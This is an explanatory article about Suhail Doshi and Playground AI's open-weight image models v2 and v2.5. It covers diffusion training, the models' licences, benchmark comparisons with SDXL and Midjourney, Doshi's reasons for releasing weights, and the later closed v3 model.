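# Suhail Doshi's defense of open models and Playground's open-weight releases

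## Suhail Doshi, Playground and open-weight image models

Suhail Doshi is a software entrepreneur and the founder of Playground AI, a company whose website lets people make and edit pictures with AI. Playground uploaded its own image model, Playground v2, to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in December 2023, and followed it with v2.5 in February 2024. Anyone could download the models and run them on their own machine. Midjourney and OpenAI, whose image generators were better known, kept theirs on company servers. Doshi has explained the choice, mostly in interviews and company posts, as a way to give something back to the people whose free work Playground had used and to help academic researchers. Playground had benefited from a model file that another company had given away.

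### Doshi's route to images

Doshi's first company, Mixpanel, sells analytics software, which records what people do inside a website or app so that the business can see which features they use. Doshi and his co-founder Tim Trefren started it in 2009, and Doshi was chief executive until April 2018, when he became chairman, according to Contrary Research. Around 2015 Mixpanel tried machine learning on its large stock of data. A team of four or five people built features to predict, for instance, which customers were about to leave. Most of this work was logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and Doshi recalled in *The AI-First Graphics Editor*, a December 2023 interview on the Latent Space podcast, that it never seemed very groundbreaking.

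His next company, Mighty, made a web browser that ran in a data centre and streamed its picture to the user's computer. The larger hope was to make a new kind of computer that nobody would ever need to upgrade. Mighty's speed was limited because JavaScript, the language of web applications, mostly uses one processor core at a time, and single cores were getting faster only slowly. Doshi (2022) announced the end of Mighty in a Twitter thread on 13 November 2022, after three and a half years. He wrote that the browser could make things twice as fast, but not five or ten times as fast. About half of the money he had raised was left, and the team would start that week on creative tools that used AI.

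In 2022 Doshi wanted Mighty's address bar to predict where a user was heading, so he went back to online AI courses and talked to OpenAI about using GPT-3, its text model. That April, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. One night, as he tells it in both of his long podcast interviews, Doshi listed the companies in every area of the AI business and looked for a gap. Most areas seemed to him either crowded or dull. He was drawn to OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out GPT-3 that had begun as little more than a text box and kept gaining controls. He expected image tools to gain even more controls, because typing commands is a poor way to steer a picture. Doshi's company Playground is named after that page.

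Doshi also thought that language was attracting most of the effort and graphics very little. He told Latent Space that before committing himself he spoke to Aditya Ramesh, a co-creator of DALL-E 2, and to "Sam", presumably OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. He asked whether they meant to build a real product around DALL-E, and offered to do something else if they did. After a couple of conversations, he said, OpenAI chose to concentrate on language, and he went ahead. This account of OpenAI's plans in 2022 rests on Doshi's recollection more than a year later. By the time of the interview, as he remarked, people were making pictures inside ChatGPT.

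### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Playground's models, like DALL-E 2, are diffusion models. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains diffusion with pictures of cats. A fixed procedure adds a little random noise to a photograph of a cat, again and again, until only noise remains. A neural network then learns to undo this noise one step at a time. After training, a user can start from fresh noise and apply the network repeatedly to produce a picture of a cat that never existed. To get a particular picture, the software also gives the network a caption at every step, so that the image fits the words.

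Doing all this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation, because a colour image 512 pixels square contains 786,432 numbers and the network has to process all of them at every step. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) put the training time of the most powerful pixel-based models at 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip. In their method, an encoder first compresses the image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. At a compression factor of 8, each side of a 512-pixel image shrinks to 64. The noising and denoising happen on the latent, and a decoder then turns the result back into pixels in a single pass. Doshi compares the compression to a JPEG file, which discards some detail to save space.

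In training, the network looks at a noisy latent and guesses the noise in it. The quantity that training tries to make small is the average of

‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where zₜ is the latent after t steps of noise, c is the caption in numerical form, ε is the true noise and ε̂ is the network's guess. The caption enters through cross-attention, a mechanism by which each region of the picture can draw on the words that matter for it. Nothing in the formula refers to beauty or good taste. A model can become excellent at removing noise and still produce pictures that few people would hang on a wall, so developers usually add a second stage of training.

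### Weights, and what a download allows

A network's weights hold what it has learned. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, describes AI weights as the learned parameters that sit on top of a model's architecture and produce an output from a given input. The architecture is the layout of the calculation, which programmers can write in a modest amount of code. The weights are the expensive part, and they are stored in a file that a company can keep private or release.

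The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of model access with several positions between closed and open. Hosted access, where people reach the model only through the company's own application, is near the closed end; the report's example is Midjourney v7. Further along, a company lets outside programs send requests to the model, or lets customers adapt it on the company's servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence permits and whether or not the training data and code are public.

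Users of a hosted image model have to accept the company's price and filters, and whichever version of the model it is currently running. People who download the weights have to supply their own graphics chips, but they can run the model without sending private images to a company. They can also examine the model, retrain it on new pictures, build it into a product and pass on copies. They can remove its safeguards too, and the developer has no way to recall the weights.

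A company can turn published weights into a product within days. In early 2023, academic researchers released the weights of InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits an image according to a written instruction, on a Thursday. Playground had read their paper and was preparing to train a similar model. Instead, it customised the researchers' model and launched it as an editing feature the following Monday, as Doshi recounted in *The Pixel Revolution with Playground AI's Suhail Doshi*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from the same weeks.

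### Open-weight and open source

Playground described v2.5 as an open-source model, and many people in the field use the term that way, but the Open Source Initiative defines it more strictly. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also supply what people need to do this, including the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same conditions apply to a developer who releases only weights and wants to call them open source.

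The training data is the contested part. Developers may withhold data they cannot legally share, such as medical records, if they describe it thoroughly. Some critics want all of it published, arguing that outsiders cannot otherwise reproduce the system. The Open Source Initiative replies in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of questions and answers, that this would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Many well-known models fall short even with the exemption for data that cannot be shared. When volunteers tried out the definition, the language models Pythia and OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. BLOOM, another language model, would probably have passed with a different licence.

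By this standard, Playground v2 and v2.5 are open-weight models. The v2.5 announcement offers weights, a technical report and a licence, but no training data or code. It would be harsh to accuse the company of misusing the term, because the definition came out eight months after v2.5 and the US government is no more careful. In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing. They would rather assess how open each component is than classify a model as open or closed.

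The distinction matters to anyone researching a model. With only the weights, a researcher can test and adapt an image generator but cannot look up what it was trained on. If it draws every surgeon as a man, the cause may be the photographs, their captions or the way the developer filtered them, and the researcher cannot tell which from the weights. The Open Source Initiative makes this complaint about open weights in general, saying that outsiders struggle to find the source of a bias without the training code and data.

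### Base models and fine-tuning

A base model is the result of the first, general stage of training, which uses a very large collection of captioned images. It can produce pictures of many subjects in many styles, but it hasn't been trained specifically to make attractive ones. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to change the model's style or abilities. Image developers often use "aligning" to mean tuning a model to produce pictures that people like, a much narrower meaning than the word has in AI safety.

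Playground named its tuned version "aesthetic" and its earlier stages "base". Doshi told Latent Space that the labels were meant to keep ordinary users from using an unfinished model by mistake, and that the company was open to a better name. He said that publishing the base stages was unusual, since developers normally release only the aligned model.

People outside the company can also fine-tune a model, and by 2023 hobbyists had done so on a large scale with Stable Diffusion, the open-weight model that Stability AI had released the year before. They produced variants such as DreamShaper, each with its own look. One of Doshi's favourites was Starlight XL, which he liked for its colour and contrast. Retraining a whole model takes a lot of computing power, so many hobbyists used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Doshi admired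 the method but thought it was still too hard for anyone who was not more or less an engineer.

### Stable Diffusion and the start of Playground

Stable Diffusion came from much the same people as latent diffusion. Robin Rombach, of the university research group in Munich, and Patrick Esser, by then at Runway, led the work, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The model went to just over a thousand researchers in the second week of August 2022, as ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported. On 22 August, Stability AI published the code and weights for everyone, in a form that ran on most recent consumer hardware, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). The licence allowed commercial use, subject to its terms. The following week, the programmer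 Willison (2022) wrote in a blog post, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing".

Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, gave Doshi a preview of the model "a week or two before it dropped", Doshi told The Cognitive Revolution. He thinks he got the weights themselves and could try them out in a programming notebook. The timing fits the research stage, though he does not say whether he was one of the thousand or simply knew Mostaque. After the public release, he noticed that everything around the model was code and that hardly anyone was building an interface for people who did not program. He wanted to build one. He introduced playgroundai.com on 13 November, less than twelve weeks after the weights became public.

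Doshi could perhaps have built some form of Playground without open weights. Jasper, a company he mentions, had built a marketing product on GPT-3 without having the model's weights. But a Playground built on DALL-E would have had to pay OpenAI for its images and work within whatever controls OpenAI offered. With open weights, Doshi could run the model on his own machines. In early 2023 he already had a couple of million dollars' worth of them, knew suppliers, and was about to order a couple of hundred more graphics chips. He said this control over hardware let the company be aggressive about speed and cost while it was giving away a great many images on its free plan. In its v2.5 announcement, Playground acknowledged that it was built on the contributions of the open source community, and on Stable Diffusion in particular.

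The same announcement dates most of the steps by which Playground went from using other people's models to training its own:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion |
| November 2022 | Doshi closes Mighty and introduces Playground |
| Late March 2023 | Playground v1, a fine-tune |
| October 2023 | Playground's cluster of 256 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, comes online |
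| December 2023 | Playground v2, the company's first model trained from scratch |
| February 2024 | Playground v2.5 |

Playground trained the weights from scratch but kept the architecture of SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL), the larger open-weight model that Stability AI had released in July 2023, for both v2 and v2.5. Doshi said this was deliberate because hobbyists had already built tools around that architecture, and he did not want to split the community by making them start again.

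## What Playground released and how good it was

### The files

Playground released Playground v2 on Hugging Face on 5 December 2023 as three models. It first trained a base model for images 256 pixels square, then trained that further into a base model for 512 pixels, and finally into the aesthetic model, which works at 1,024 pixels. Playground described the 256-pixel model as mainly for research and warned that its images tend not to be very attractive. The company also published MJHQ-30K, a benchmark made from 30,000 Midjourney images. Its older v1 model was also available for download, according to The Decoder's *Playground v2 is a new text-to-image model*.

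With v2.5, Playground released less of the model than before but explained more about how it was trained. Playground's Hugging Face folder holds the final tuned weights, in a 13.9-gigabyte file and a lower-precision copy half that size, but no base models. *Playground v2.5* (Li, Kamko and colleagues, 2024), a technical report with Doshi among its six authors, describes the training method.

Playground kept the training images, captions and training code private for both v2 and v2.5. Doshi had told Latent Space that much of the progress in v2 came from unglamorous work on data, such as improving captions and choosing and filtering datasets. Outsiders therefore could not check this work.

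The claim that Playground trained its models from scratch also needs a small qualification. According to the v2.5 model card, Playground used two existing text encoders, which turn a prompt into numbers, and left them unchanged.

### What the licences allow

Playground wrote a community licence for each model. The numbered clauses of the two licences differ only in the model's name, the date and one added sentence. The first clause of the v2 licence (Playground, 2023) lets anyone use, copy, modify and distribute the model for research or business, free of charge. Anyone who distributes the model must include the licence and a notice naming it, and hold their own users to the same restrictions.

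The same clause forbids using the model or its pictures to improve any other text-to-image model. This protects Playground from a rival that might train on its outputs. But a university group that trained its own generator partly on v2's pictures would also break the licence, even though Playground had released the base models to help academic research. The v2.5 licence (Playground, 2024) keeps the ban. On Hugging Face, justinlau, in *Clarify permission to fine tune*, added a sentence expressly permitting people to fine-tune v2.5 itself. The original wording already exempted derivative works, so the new sentence clarified the rule more than it changed it.

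Clause 2 limits commercial use. A company must ask Playground for a separate licence if image generation or editing is a core part of its business and its products of that kind had more than a million users in the previous month. Playground may refuse. A newspaper with ten million readers could therefore illustrate its articles with v2 for free, while a photo-editing app with 1.1 million monthly users would need permission.

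Clauses 3 and 4 exclude warranties and liability. Under clause 5, users own their modifications, but they lose their licence if they sue anyone claiming that the model or its outputs infringe their intellectual property. They must also cover Playground against claims arising from their own use. Clause 6 lets Playground end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model. Clause 7 sends disputes to California courts.

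An attachment to the v2 licence forbids eleven uses, including breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassing people and spreading falsehoods to harm someone. Others, such as giving medical advice or predicting whether a person will commit fraud, have little to do with making pictures. Sexual images of adults aren't on the list, though a fake nude of a real person could fall under the ban on harassment.

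Playground accurately described v2 as having "open weights" at launch, but two months later it wrote that it had "open-sourced" v2.5. The missing code and data, the list of forbidden uses and the million-user limit all put v2.5 outside the definition that the Open Source Initiative later published. By February 2024, though, open source software had long meant freedom to use a program for any purpose. The ScanCode database of software licences lists Playground's v2 licence as "Proprietary Free". Hobbyists and small companies could still do nearly everything that an open source licence would have allowed.

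### Why the black backgrounds came out grey

Stable Diffusion could not reliably make a picture of "solid black color", and SDXL had trouble placing a subject on a plain black background. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, traced the fault in Stable Diffusion to the last step of the noising process. By then the training picture should have dissolved entirely into noise, but a little of it remained. After the thousandth and final step, the latent was

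z_T = 0.068 z₀ + 0.998 ε

where z₀ is the latent of the clean picture and ε is random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Seven per cent of the picture is too little to preserve fine detail, but the overall brightness can still be detected because averaging over many positions cancels most of the noise. The 64 × 64 latent of a 512-pixel image has 4,096 positions, and the average of 4,096 such random numbers is typically only about 1/64, or 0.016, from zero. If the latent of a very dark picture averages −1, what is left of the picture shifts the average of the noisy latent by −0.068, more than four times the typical chance variation. In training, the network learns to use this shift to work out how bright the finished picture should be. When a user asks for a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, whose average is close to zero, so the network produces medium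 brightness whatever the prompt.

SDXL's developers had used a workaround called offset noise, and Playground used it for v2 too. Offset noise shifts all the noise in a latent channel up or down by the same random amount. This makes the channel's average a less reliable guide to brightness, so the network learns to ignore it. Lin and colleagues considered this a trick that didn't fix the underlying fault and could make pictures too bright or too dark. Li and colleagues still found SDXL's colours muted.

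For v2.5, Playground trained a new model with EDM, a framework Tero Karras and colleagues published in 2022. EDM adds noise of strength σ without shrinking the picture, so the noisy latent is z₀ + σε. By default σ goes up to 80, a setting that *Stretching Each Dollar* (2025) also uses. In the example above, chance variation of about 80/64, or 1.25, would now mostly hide the dark picture's average of −1. Averaging over a larger picture cancels more of the noise, so larger pictures need more noise to hide the same signal. Li and colleagues therefore shifted training on high-resolution images towards higher noise levels. Playground's announcement showed a frog that v2.5 had drawn in front of a solid black background, next to SDXL's failed attempts.

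### Image shapes and human preferences

Developers usually begin training on square images, and a model that has seen mostly squares does badly with tall or wide ones. It may, for example, draw the subject twice. SDXL's developers tried to prevent this by sorting the training images into groups of similar shape, called buckets, but most of the images were still square. For v2.5, Li and colleagues also used buckets but drew from them more evenly.

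They then tuned the model to reduce malformed faces and bodies, because people quickly notice such errors and will reject an otherwise beautiful picture with a twisted hand. Following the method Meta used for its image model Emu, Playground used user ratings to assemble a set of very good images from several sources and fine-tuned the model on them. The team compared versions of the set by looking at grids of pictures the model made from a fixed list of prompts. They focused on faces, eyes, hair and lighting because of user feedback and how people used the product. Li and colleagues published no test of each change on its own, so it is hard to know how much of v2.5's improvement came from better noise and how much from better training pictures.

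### What Playground's users preferred

Playground tested its models by showing people on its website two images for the same prompt, without saying which model had made which. For v2, the study covered more than 2,600 prompts, some from a public set called PartiPrompts and about a thousand from Playground's own set. Playground told users to consider both how the picture looked and how well it matched the prompt. They preferred v2 to SDXL 2.5 times as often as the reverse.

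People probably judged the images for many of the company's own prompts by their looks. Doshi told Latent Space that the prompts included requests no model could handle, such as a horse riding an astronaut or a giraffe underneath a microwave. Since all the models failed, he said, people were just picking the most attractive image.

In the main v2.5 study, at least seven people judged each pair of images on looks alone, and a model won the pair only if it led by two votes or more. v2.5 won 4.8 times as often as SDXL and 2.4 times as often as PixArt-α, another open-weight model. It also beat v2, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney v5.2, though the text of the announcement gives no ratios for these.

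A ratio of 2.5 wins to each loss is a win rate of about 71%, and a ratio of 4.8 is about 83%. Li and colleagues say the v2 study had the same set-up, so both percentages are shares of the image pairs that had a winner, not of individual votes. With seven voters, a model needs five votes to win a pair, because four against three counts as a tie. If every voter had an independent 60% chance of choosing v2.5, it would win about 42% of the pairs, lose about 10% and tie the rest. A fairly modest preference would therefore give a ratio of about 4.4 to 1. Real voters agree more about some pairs than others, which weakens the effect, but a ratio of 4.8 still does not mean that five in six people preferred v2.5.

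The voters were also Playground's own users. Li and colleagues argue that this is the harshest test of whether a model is useful to customers, and they have a point. But it made the comparison with Midjourney less neutral, because the prompts came from Playground's users and so, apparently, did the ratings that helped choose the tuning images.

Which model wins can also depend on what voters are asked. *SDXL* (2023), a paper by Stability AI's researchers, reported 17,153 comparisons between an early version of SDXL and Midjourney v5.1, in which people voted on how well each picture matched the prompt. SDXL won 54.9% of the time. Five months later, Doshi was still calling Midjourney the best image generator.

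### FID and the Midjourney yardstick

User studies are slow, so Playground also used an automatic score, FID, which compares a whole set of generated images with a whole set of reference images. An image-recognition network called Inception first turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. For each set, the software then calculates the average of these lists, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. The score is

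FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

where r stands for the reference set, g for the generated set, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part measures how far apart the averages are, and the rest measures the difference in variety. If each image had only one number, the formula would reduce to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ now means the standard deviation. Two sets with averages of 5 and 4 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 would then score 1 + 1 = 2. Identical sets score 0.

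The reference set, MJHQ-30K, contains 3,000 Midjourney 5.2 images in each of ten categories, including people, fashion and logos. Playground selected the images using automatic scores for beauty and for how well they matched the prompt. On Playground's own test, where lower is better, v2.5 scored less than half as much as SDXL. The team had also checked this score during training to see whether the model was improving, which may have given v2.5 a small advantage.

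A low score means that a model's pictures, taken together, resemble Midjourney's. The score doesn't measure whether the pictures fit their prompts, since shuffling them among the prompts would leave it unchanged. A model also wouldn't score better for surpassing Midjourney, because any difference counts against it. Doshi told Latent Space that he had picked Midjourney because it was the best, and that if Playground surpassed it, the company would come up with another benchmark. He also called FID "generally a bad metric", useful up to a point and then irrelevant.

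Playground's researchers later came to prefer FD-DINOv2, a score calculated much like FID but with a newer network. In *Playground v3* (2024), the report on the next model, they found it more sensitive to the shapes of objects. On one set of prompts from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, v2.5 had a better FID than v3 at 512 pixels (10.63 against 13.79, where lower is better), but v3 had a better FD-DINOv2 score (160.84 against 182.00, where lower is also better).

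### Tests from outside the company

*SANA 1.5* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports MJHQ-30K scores in which v2.5's lead over SDXL almost disappears. Most of the researchers work at Nvidia or universities, but one works at Playground. The paper also lists results on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the objects, numbers and colours in the prompt. FLUX-dev and SD3-medium are newer open-weight models.

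| Model | FID, Li and colleagues (lower is closer) | FID, Xie and colleagues (lower is closer) | GenEval, Xie and colleagues (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 9.55 | 6.63 | 0.55 |
| Playground v2 | 7.07 | – | – |
| Playground v2.5 | 4.48 | 6.09 | 0.56 |
| SD3-medium | – | 11.92 | 0.62 |
| FLUX-dev | – | 10.15 | 0.67 |

The two columns of FID scores probably reflect different settings. For example, Li and colleagues ran SDXL with its refiner, an extra model that touches up the picture. Still, a lead that depends so heavily on the set-up is weak evidence of quality. The GenEval column suggests that v2.5 was prettier than SDXL but barely better at following instructions, and Playground itself said that matching images to text was something to work on next. Newer models followed instructions better, but their images looked less like Midjourney's. In *Transition Models* (2025), SD3.5-Large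 has an FID of 14.68 on MJHQ-30K, much worse than v2.5's, but on DPG-Bench, a test with long, detailed prompts, it scores 83.2 to v2.5's 75.5.

The best outside evidence on how good the images look comes from GenAI Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see pictures from two unnamed models and vote. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes such arenas as the closest available substitute for measuring real users' satisfaction. Jiang, Ku and colleagues at the University of Waterloo (*GenAI Arena*, 2024) collected about 6,300 votes on image generators between February and October 2024. They ranked 16 models by Elo rating, a system also used in chess, in which a model rated d points above another is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests.

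v2.5 came first with 1,122 points and v2 fourth with 1,072, while SDXL was thirteenth. The tenth model had 1,019 points, so v2.5 led SDXL by at least 103, which implies that it would win at least 64% of individual votes between them. This supports Playground's claim of a clear improvement, though it cannot confirm the size of the 4.8 ratio, which counted pairs. Jiang and colleagues took SDXL's low rank as a sign of how much training data matters, since the Playground models share its architecture. That is plausible for v2, which also used offset noise, but v2.5 had a new noise framework as well.

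Playground v2.5 ranked first but was effectively tied with FLUX.1-dev, which had 1,114 points with a margin of error of more than 40. Jiang and colleagues also warned that a model can gain points by meeting weak opponents often, and v2.5 had met the low-ranked SDXL-Turbo 93 times, compared with about 50 times for each of the others. The arena included only models with public weights, so its results can't be used to check Playground's reported wins over Midjourney and DALL·E 3.

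## The case from competition and research, and what came of it

### Why train a model and then give it away

Two days after the release of v2, the hosts of Latent Space asked Doshi why Playground had trained its own model and published the weights. He first said that foundation models for images, the large general models on which other products depend, were still "very underinvested". He compared them to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which came well before most businesses had a use for such systems. People typed a prompt, got a nice picture with odd hands, and perhaps put it in a blog post. Playground's users liked Stable Diffusion, but Doshi thought it had not gone nearly far enough. The company could wait for somebody else to improve image models or do it itself.

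This was a reason to train a model but not to publish it. Midjourney was improving its image models too, and it kept the weights private. Doshi argued for publishing because open models had, in his view, stalled since SDXL came out in July, and because Playground wanted to give something back to the people around Stable Diffusion, who had given it so much. He was concerned about the pace of progress rather than the market power of OpenAI or Midjourney.

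Image products were already attracting investment. In the same interview, Doshi counted about ten companies that had tried one new kind of interactive editor, and Playground had just raised $40 million. His case was stronger for the underlying models, because few companies were training new ones that others could download.

The claim of a stall is harder to accept. SDXL was only five months old, and one of the hosts pointed out that SDXL Turbo had come out since. Doshi replied that Turbo was a distilled model, which gives up some quality for speed. PixArt-α, which used a newer architecture, had also come out that autumn. But Doshi was used to faster progress. He described how a research paper would appear, somebody would post sample code two days later, a model would follow two days after that, and soon nine competing products would have the feature.

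That speed was part of what Playground owed to the community, which Doshi likened to the Homebrew Computer Club, a group of early personal-computer hobbyists. Playground's website offered styles that hobbyists had made, and the company often took the best add-ons from Civitai, a site where they share their work. It also borrowed methods. Li and colleagues credit Guttenberg and CrossLabs with offset noise, which went into v2, and the company NovelAI with the practice of grouping training images by shape.

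This debt gave Playground a good reason to publish something, but it had no fixed size, so it didn't determine whether the company should publish every model or how long it should keep publishing.

### A start for small laboratories

Doshi said he often met academics who had one A100, or eight at best. The A100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and Playground had 256 of the newer H100s. A training run that took Playground's cluster one month would take eight H100s 32 months and a single one more than 21 years, if the work divided perfectly among the chips. The slower A100s would take even longer.

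With the 512-pixel base model, a laboratory could skip most of that work and experiment using less computation than the finished model required. The latent of a 1,024-pixel image has four times as many positions as that of a 512-pixel image, so the parts of the network that compare every position with every other need 16 times as much computation. The base model also had no house style yet, so a researcher could apply a new tuning method without first undoing Playground's tuning.

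When asked what research he wanted, Doshi listed problems that bothered his users. He wanted models that could keep a person's face the same from one picture to the next, copy a style, reason about what an image shows, and handle many kinds of editing. His wife had recently asked when Playground would be able to make their son smile in a photo for a holiday card. He said existing tools could attempt it, but the result might look crooked even after five tries. Meta had published only a paper on Emu Edit, its model for many editing tasks. If a university group used v2 to solve one of these problems, the group would get a publication and Playground might get a new feature.

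Doshi's decision to keep SDXL's architecture helped researchers and hobbyists, though it didn't make everything interchangeable. He gave the example of ControlNet, an add-on that lets a user guide a picture with an outline or a pose. He said a developer could reuse the code for v2 after changing perhaps one line, but would still have to retrain the add-on. v2.5 needed more adjustment, because software that runs a diffusion model has to remove noise on the schedule used in its training, and v2.5 was trained on a new one. Li and colleagues promised extensions for A1111 and ComfyUI, two popular programs for running image models at home.

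Since v2.5 came without base models, the part of the release that Doshi had designed for academics lasted for only one model.

### Gift and advertisement

The releases were also good for business. Playground introduced the v2 weights as an "early preview" of increasingly powerful models, and invited readers to try v2 on its website before telling them where to download it. Playground also had a reason to want the open-model community's goodwill, because it recruited there. Playground mentioned twice in the v2.5 announcement that it was hiring, and Doshi told Latent Space that the person who had brought LoRA to Stable Diffusion was already working with the company on some projects.

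Hobbyists also tested the model for free. Doshi said Playground would watch what people did with v2, find out what they were unhappy about and fix it. He already had two problems in mind, blurry or misshapen eyes and a limited range of colour, and v2.5 addressed both.

Playground gave up less than it might seem by publishing the weights. The company kept its editor, its servers and its users, who were making millions of images a day. Doshi thought he could collect tens of thousands of ratings a day by asking them to judge the lighting or colour of a picture they had just made. Somebody who downloaded v2 got none of this. The licence also required large image businesses to get permission before using the model.

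Doshi seems not to have expected to give everything away. "Certainly we would train a better model than what we gave out," he said, adding that open models still needed some progress. He may have meant that Playground would keep its best work for itself, or only that v2 was a first attempt. Both readings fit Playground's later decisions: it released the weights of the better v2.5 within three months, but not those of v3.

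The gratitude could be sincere even if the releases were also deliberate marketing. While Playground was a small company trying to attract hobbyists, giving them a model was a sensible way both to repay them and to win them over, so we can't tell from the v2 and v2.5 releases which motive mattered more.

### Downloads, comparisons and citations

In February 2024 Playground reported more than 135,000 downloads of v2 in the previous month. That is a lot for a model less than three months old, but the figure doesn't measure how many people used it or whether they kept using it. A server can add to the total each time it restarts and downloads a new copy, and a hobbyist may stop using the model after one evening.

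Playground also noted that the paper on Stable Cascade, a new image model from Stability AI, used v2 as a reference. Seven months after releasing SDXL, Stability AI was comparing its next model with Playground's retrained version of SDXL. If Doshi wanted to revive progress on open models, this is the best sign that v2 helped.

Papers published in 2025 still cite the v2.5 report, including *Jodi*, *Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pre-Trained MLLMs*, and *FLUX-Reason-6M & PRISM-Bench*, which presents a dataset and a benchmark for image generators. But researchers can cite a report without running the model, and they also cite reports on closed models. The blind votes in GenAI Arena are better evidence for open weights, because Jiang and colleagues could put v2.5 on their site without asking Playground or paying it for each picture.

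MJHQ-30K may have been more useful to researchers than either model. *SANA 1.5* and *Transition Models*, both from 2025, report MJHQ-30K scores for much newer systems. That is a reason to share test data, which a company can do while keeping its weights private.

Doshi had hoped for new methods that started from the base models. The successes Playground listed in February 2024 were downloads and comparisons, which are easier to achieve. About ten weeks was probably too short for an academic group to invent, test and write up a method.

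### Playground v3

By spring 2024, Doshi was discussing how long the releases should continue. The Gradient's *Suhail Doshi* (2024), a podcast interview from 16 May, has about three minutes on open source and Playground's strategy, then more than six under the heading "When to stop open-sourcing?" Playground announced v3 four months later.

Playground was now selling a different product. Lightcone Podcast's *The Hunt for State of the Art (with Suhail Doshi)* (2024) presents it as an app that people can talk to as they would to a graphic designer. Playground built v3 for that job, which required it to put legible text on posters, follow long instructions about layout, and match exact colours. In its launch post, Playground wrote that aesthetics had become "saturated as a benchmark". The post linked to a technical report and a product page but offered no weights, and Playground gave no reason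 there for the change.

v3 had little in common with SDXL. According to *Playground v3*, it had 24 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and Playground built it around Llama 3 8B, a language model whose weights Meta had published. Llama reads the prompt once. Each layer of the image model then uses the output of the corresponding layer of Llama, so it can draw on everything from single words to the sense of whole sentences. Playground trained the image model and left Llama unchanged. The first Playground model to arrive without weights therefore had another company's open-weight model inside it.

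Playground did give researchers CapsBench in return, a set of 200 images with 2,471 questions for testing software that describes pictures. It also published a detailed technical report that includes experiments that failed. Late in training, for example, the model sometimes stopped producing meaningful images. Each training step calculates a gradient for every parameter, which determines the direction and size of its next change. The usual remedy is to shrink large gradients, but this doesn't alter the direction of the change, and the model could still collapse. Playground's team instead counted the unusually large gradients at each step and discarded the whole step when there were too many, a method any laboratory can use without having v3.

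In 2023 Doshi had hoped to publish a benchmark that closely reflected what real users wanted. For v3 the team built a test called DPG-bench Hard from images that users had rated, but described it as internal. v3 scored 88.6% on it, against 80.1% for Ideogram 2.0 and 78.7% for Flux-pro, two commercial rivals.

The same report shows how useful other developers' open weights are for testing. One test required 30,000 images from short captions and 30,000 from long ones for every model. At full resolution, Playground's researchers compared v3 only with open models, because generating so many images was a heavy task. Anyone who later wanted to run the same test on v3 would have had to generate 60,000 images through Playground's own service.

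Playground may have stopped releasing open weights partly because of model size. At two bytes per parameter, v3's image model would take up about 48 gigabytes, roughly seven times as much as the smaller v2.5 file, and few hobbyists own a graphics card with that much memory. Existing SDXL tools would not have worked with it either. But a university group with eight A100s could have run it, so Doshi's argument about academics still applied.

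A commercial reason seems more likely. Playground had published v2.5 while claiming that its images looked better than Midjourney's, so a lead over rivals alone had not made the company withhold a model. By September 2024, however, it was aiming at people who needed a logo or a poster, and v3 was what set its product apart. Doshi had told Latent Space the year before that hobbyists were the first customers and businesses would probably come next. Giving a model away made more sense when the company mainly needed hobbyists' attention.

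In a letter dated 5 December 2025, Playground (2025) introduced a new team that had completed its purchase of the company about a month earlier. It also thanked Doshi and four others from the previous team and promised product updates. Anyone who had already downloaded v2 or v2.5 could go on running the model under its licence after the sale, but people who relied on v3 needed the new owners to keep it online.

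### Open image models after Playground

Open models did not stall again when Playground stopped publishing weights. Playground's researchers compared v3 with six of them at full resolution: PixArt-Sigma, Hunyuan-DiT, AuraFlow, Lumina-Next, SD3-Medium and Flux-dev. All six had come out within nine months of v2, from developers that included Tencent, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which Robin Rombach co-founded. None was a retrained Playground model. v2 may have raised the standard they had to meet, but open image generation would very likely have advanced without it.

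More open-weight image models followed in 2025. In April, the Chinese company StepFun published Step1X-Edit, a model for general image editing, one of the things Doshi had found missing in 2023. In August, Alibaba released Qwen-Image under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence with no limit on the number of users. In November, Black Forest Labs published the weights of FLUX.2 [dev], which has 32 billion parameters, showing that a company could publish an image model larger than v3.

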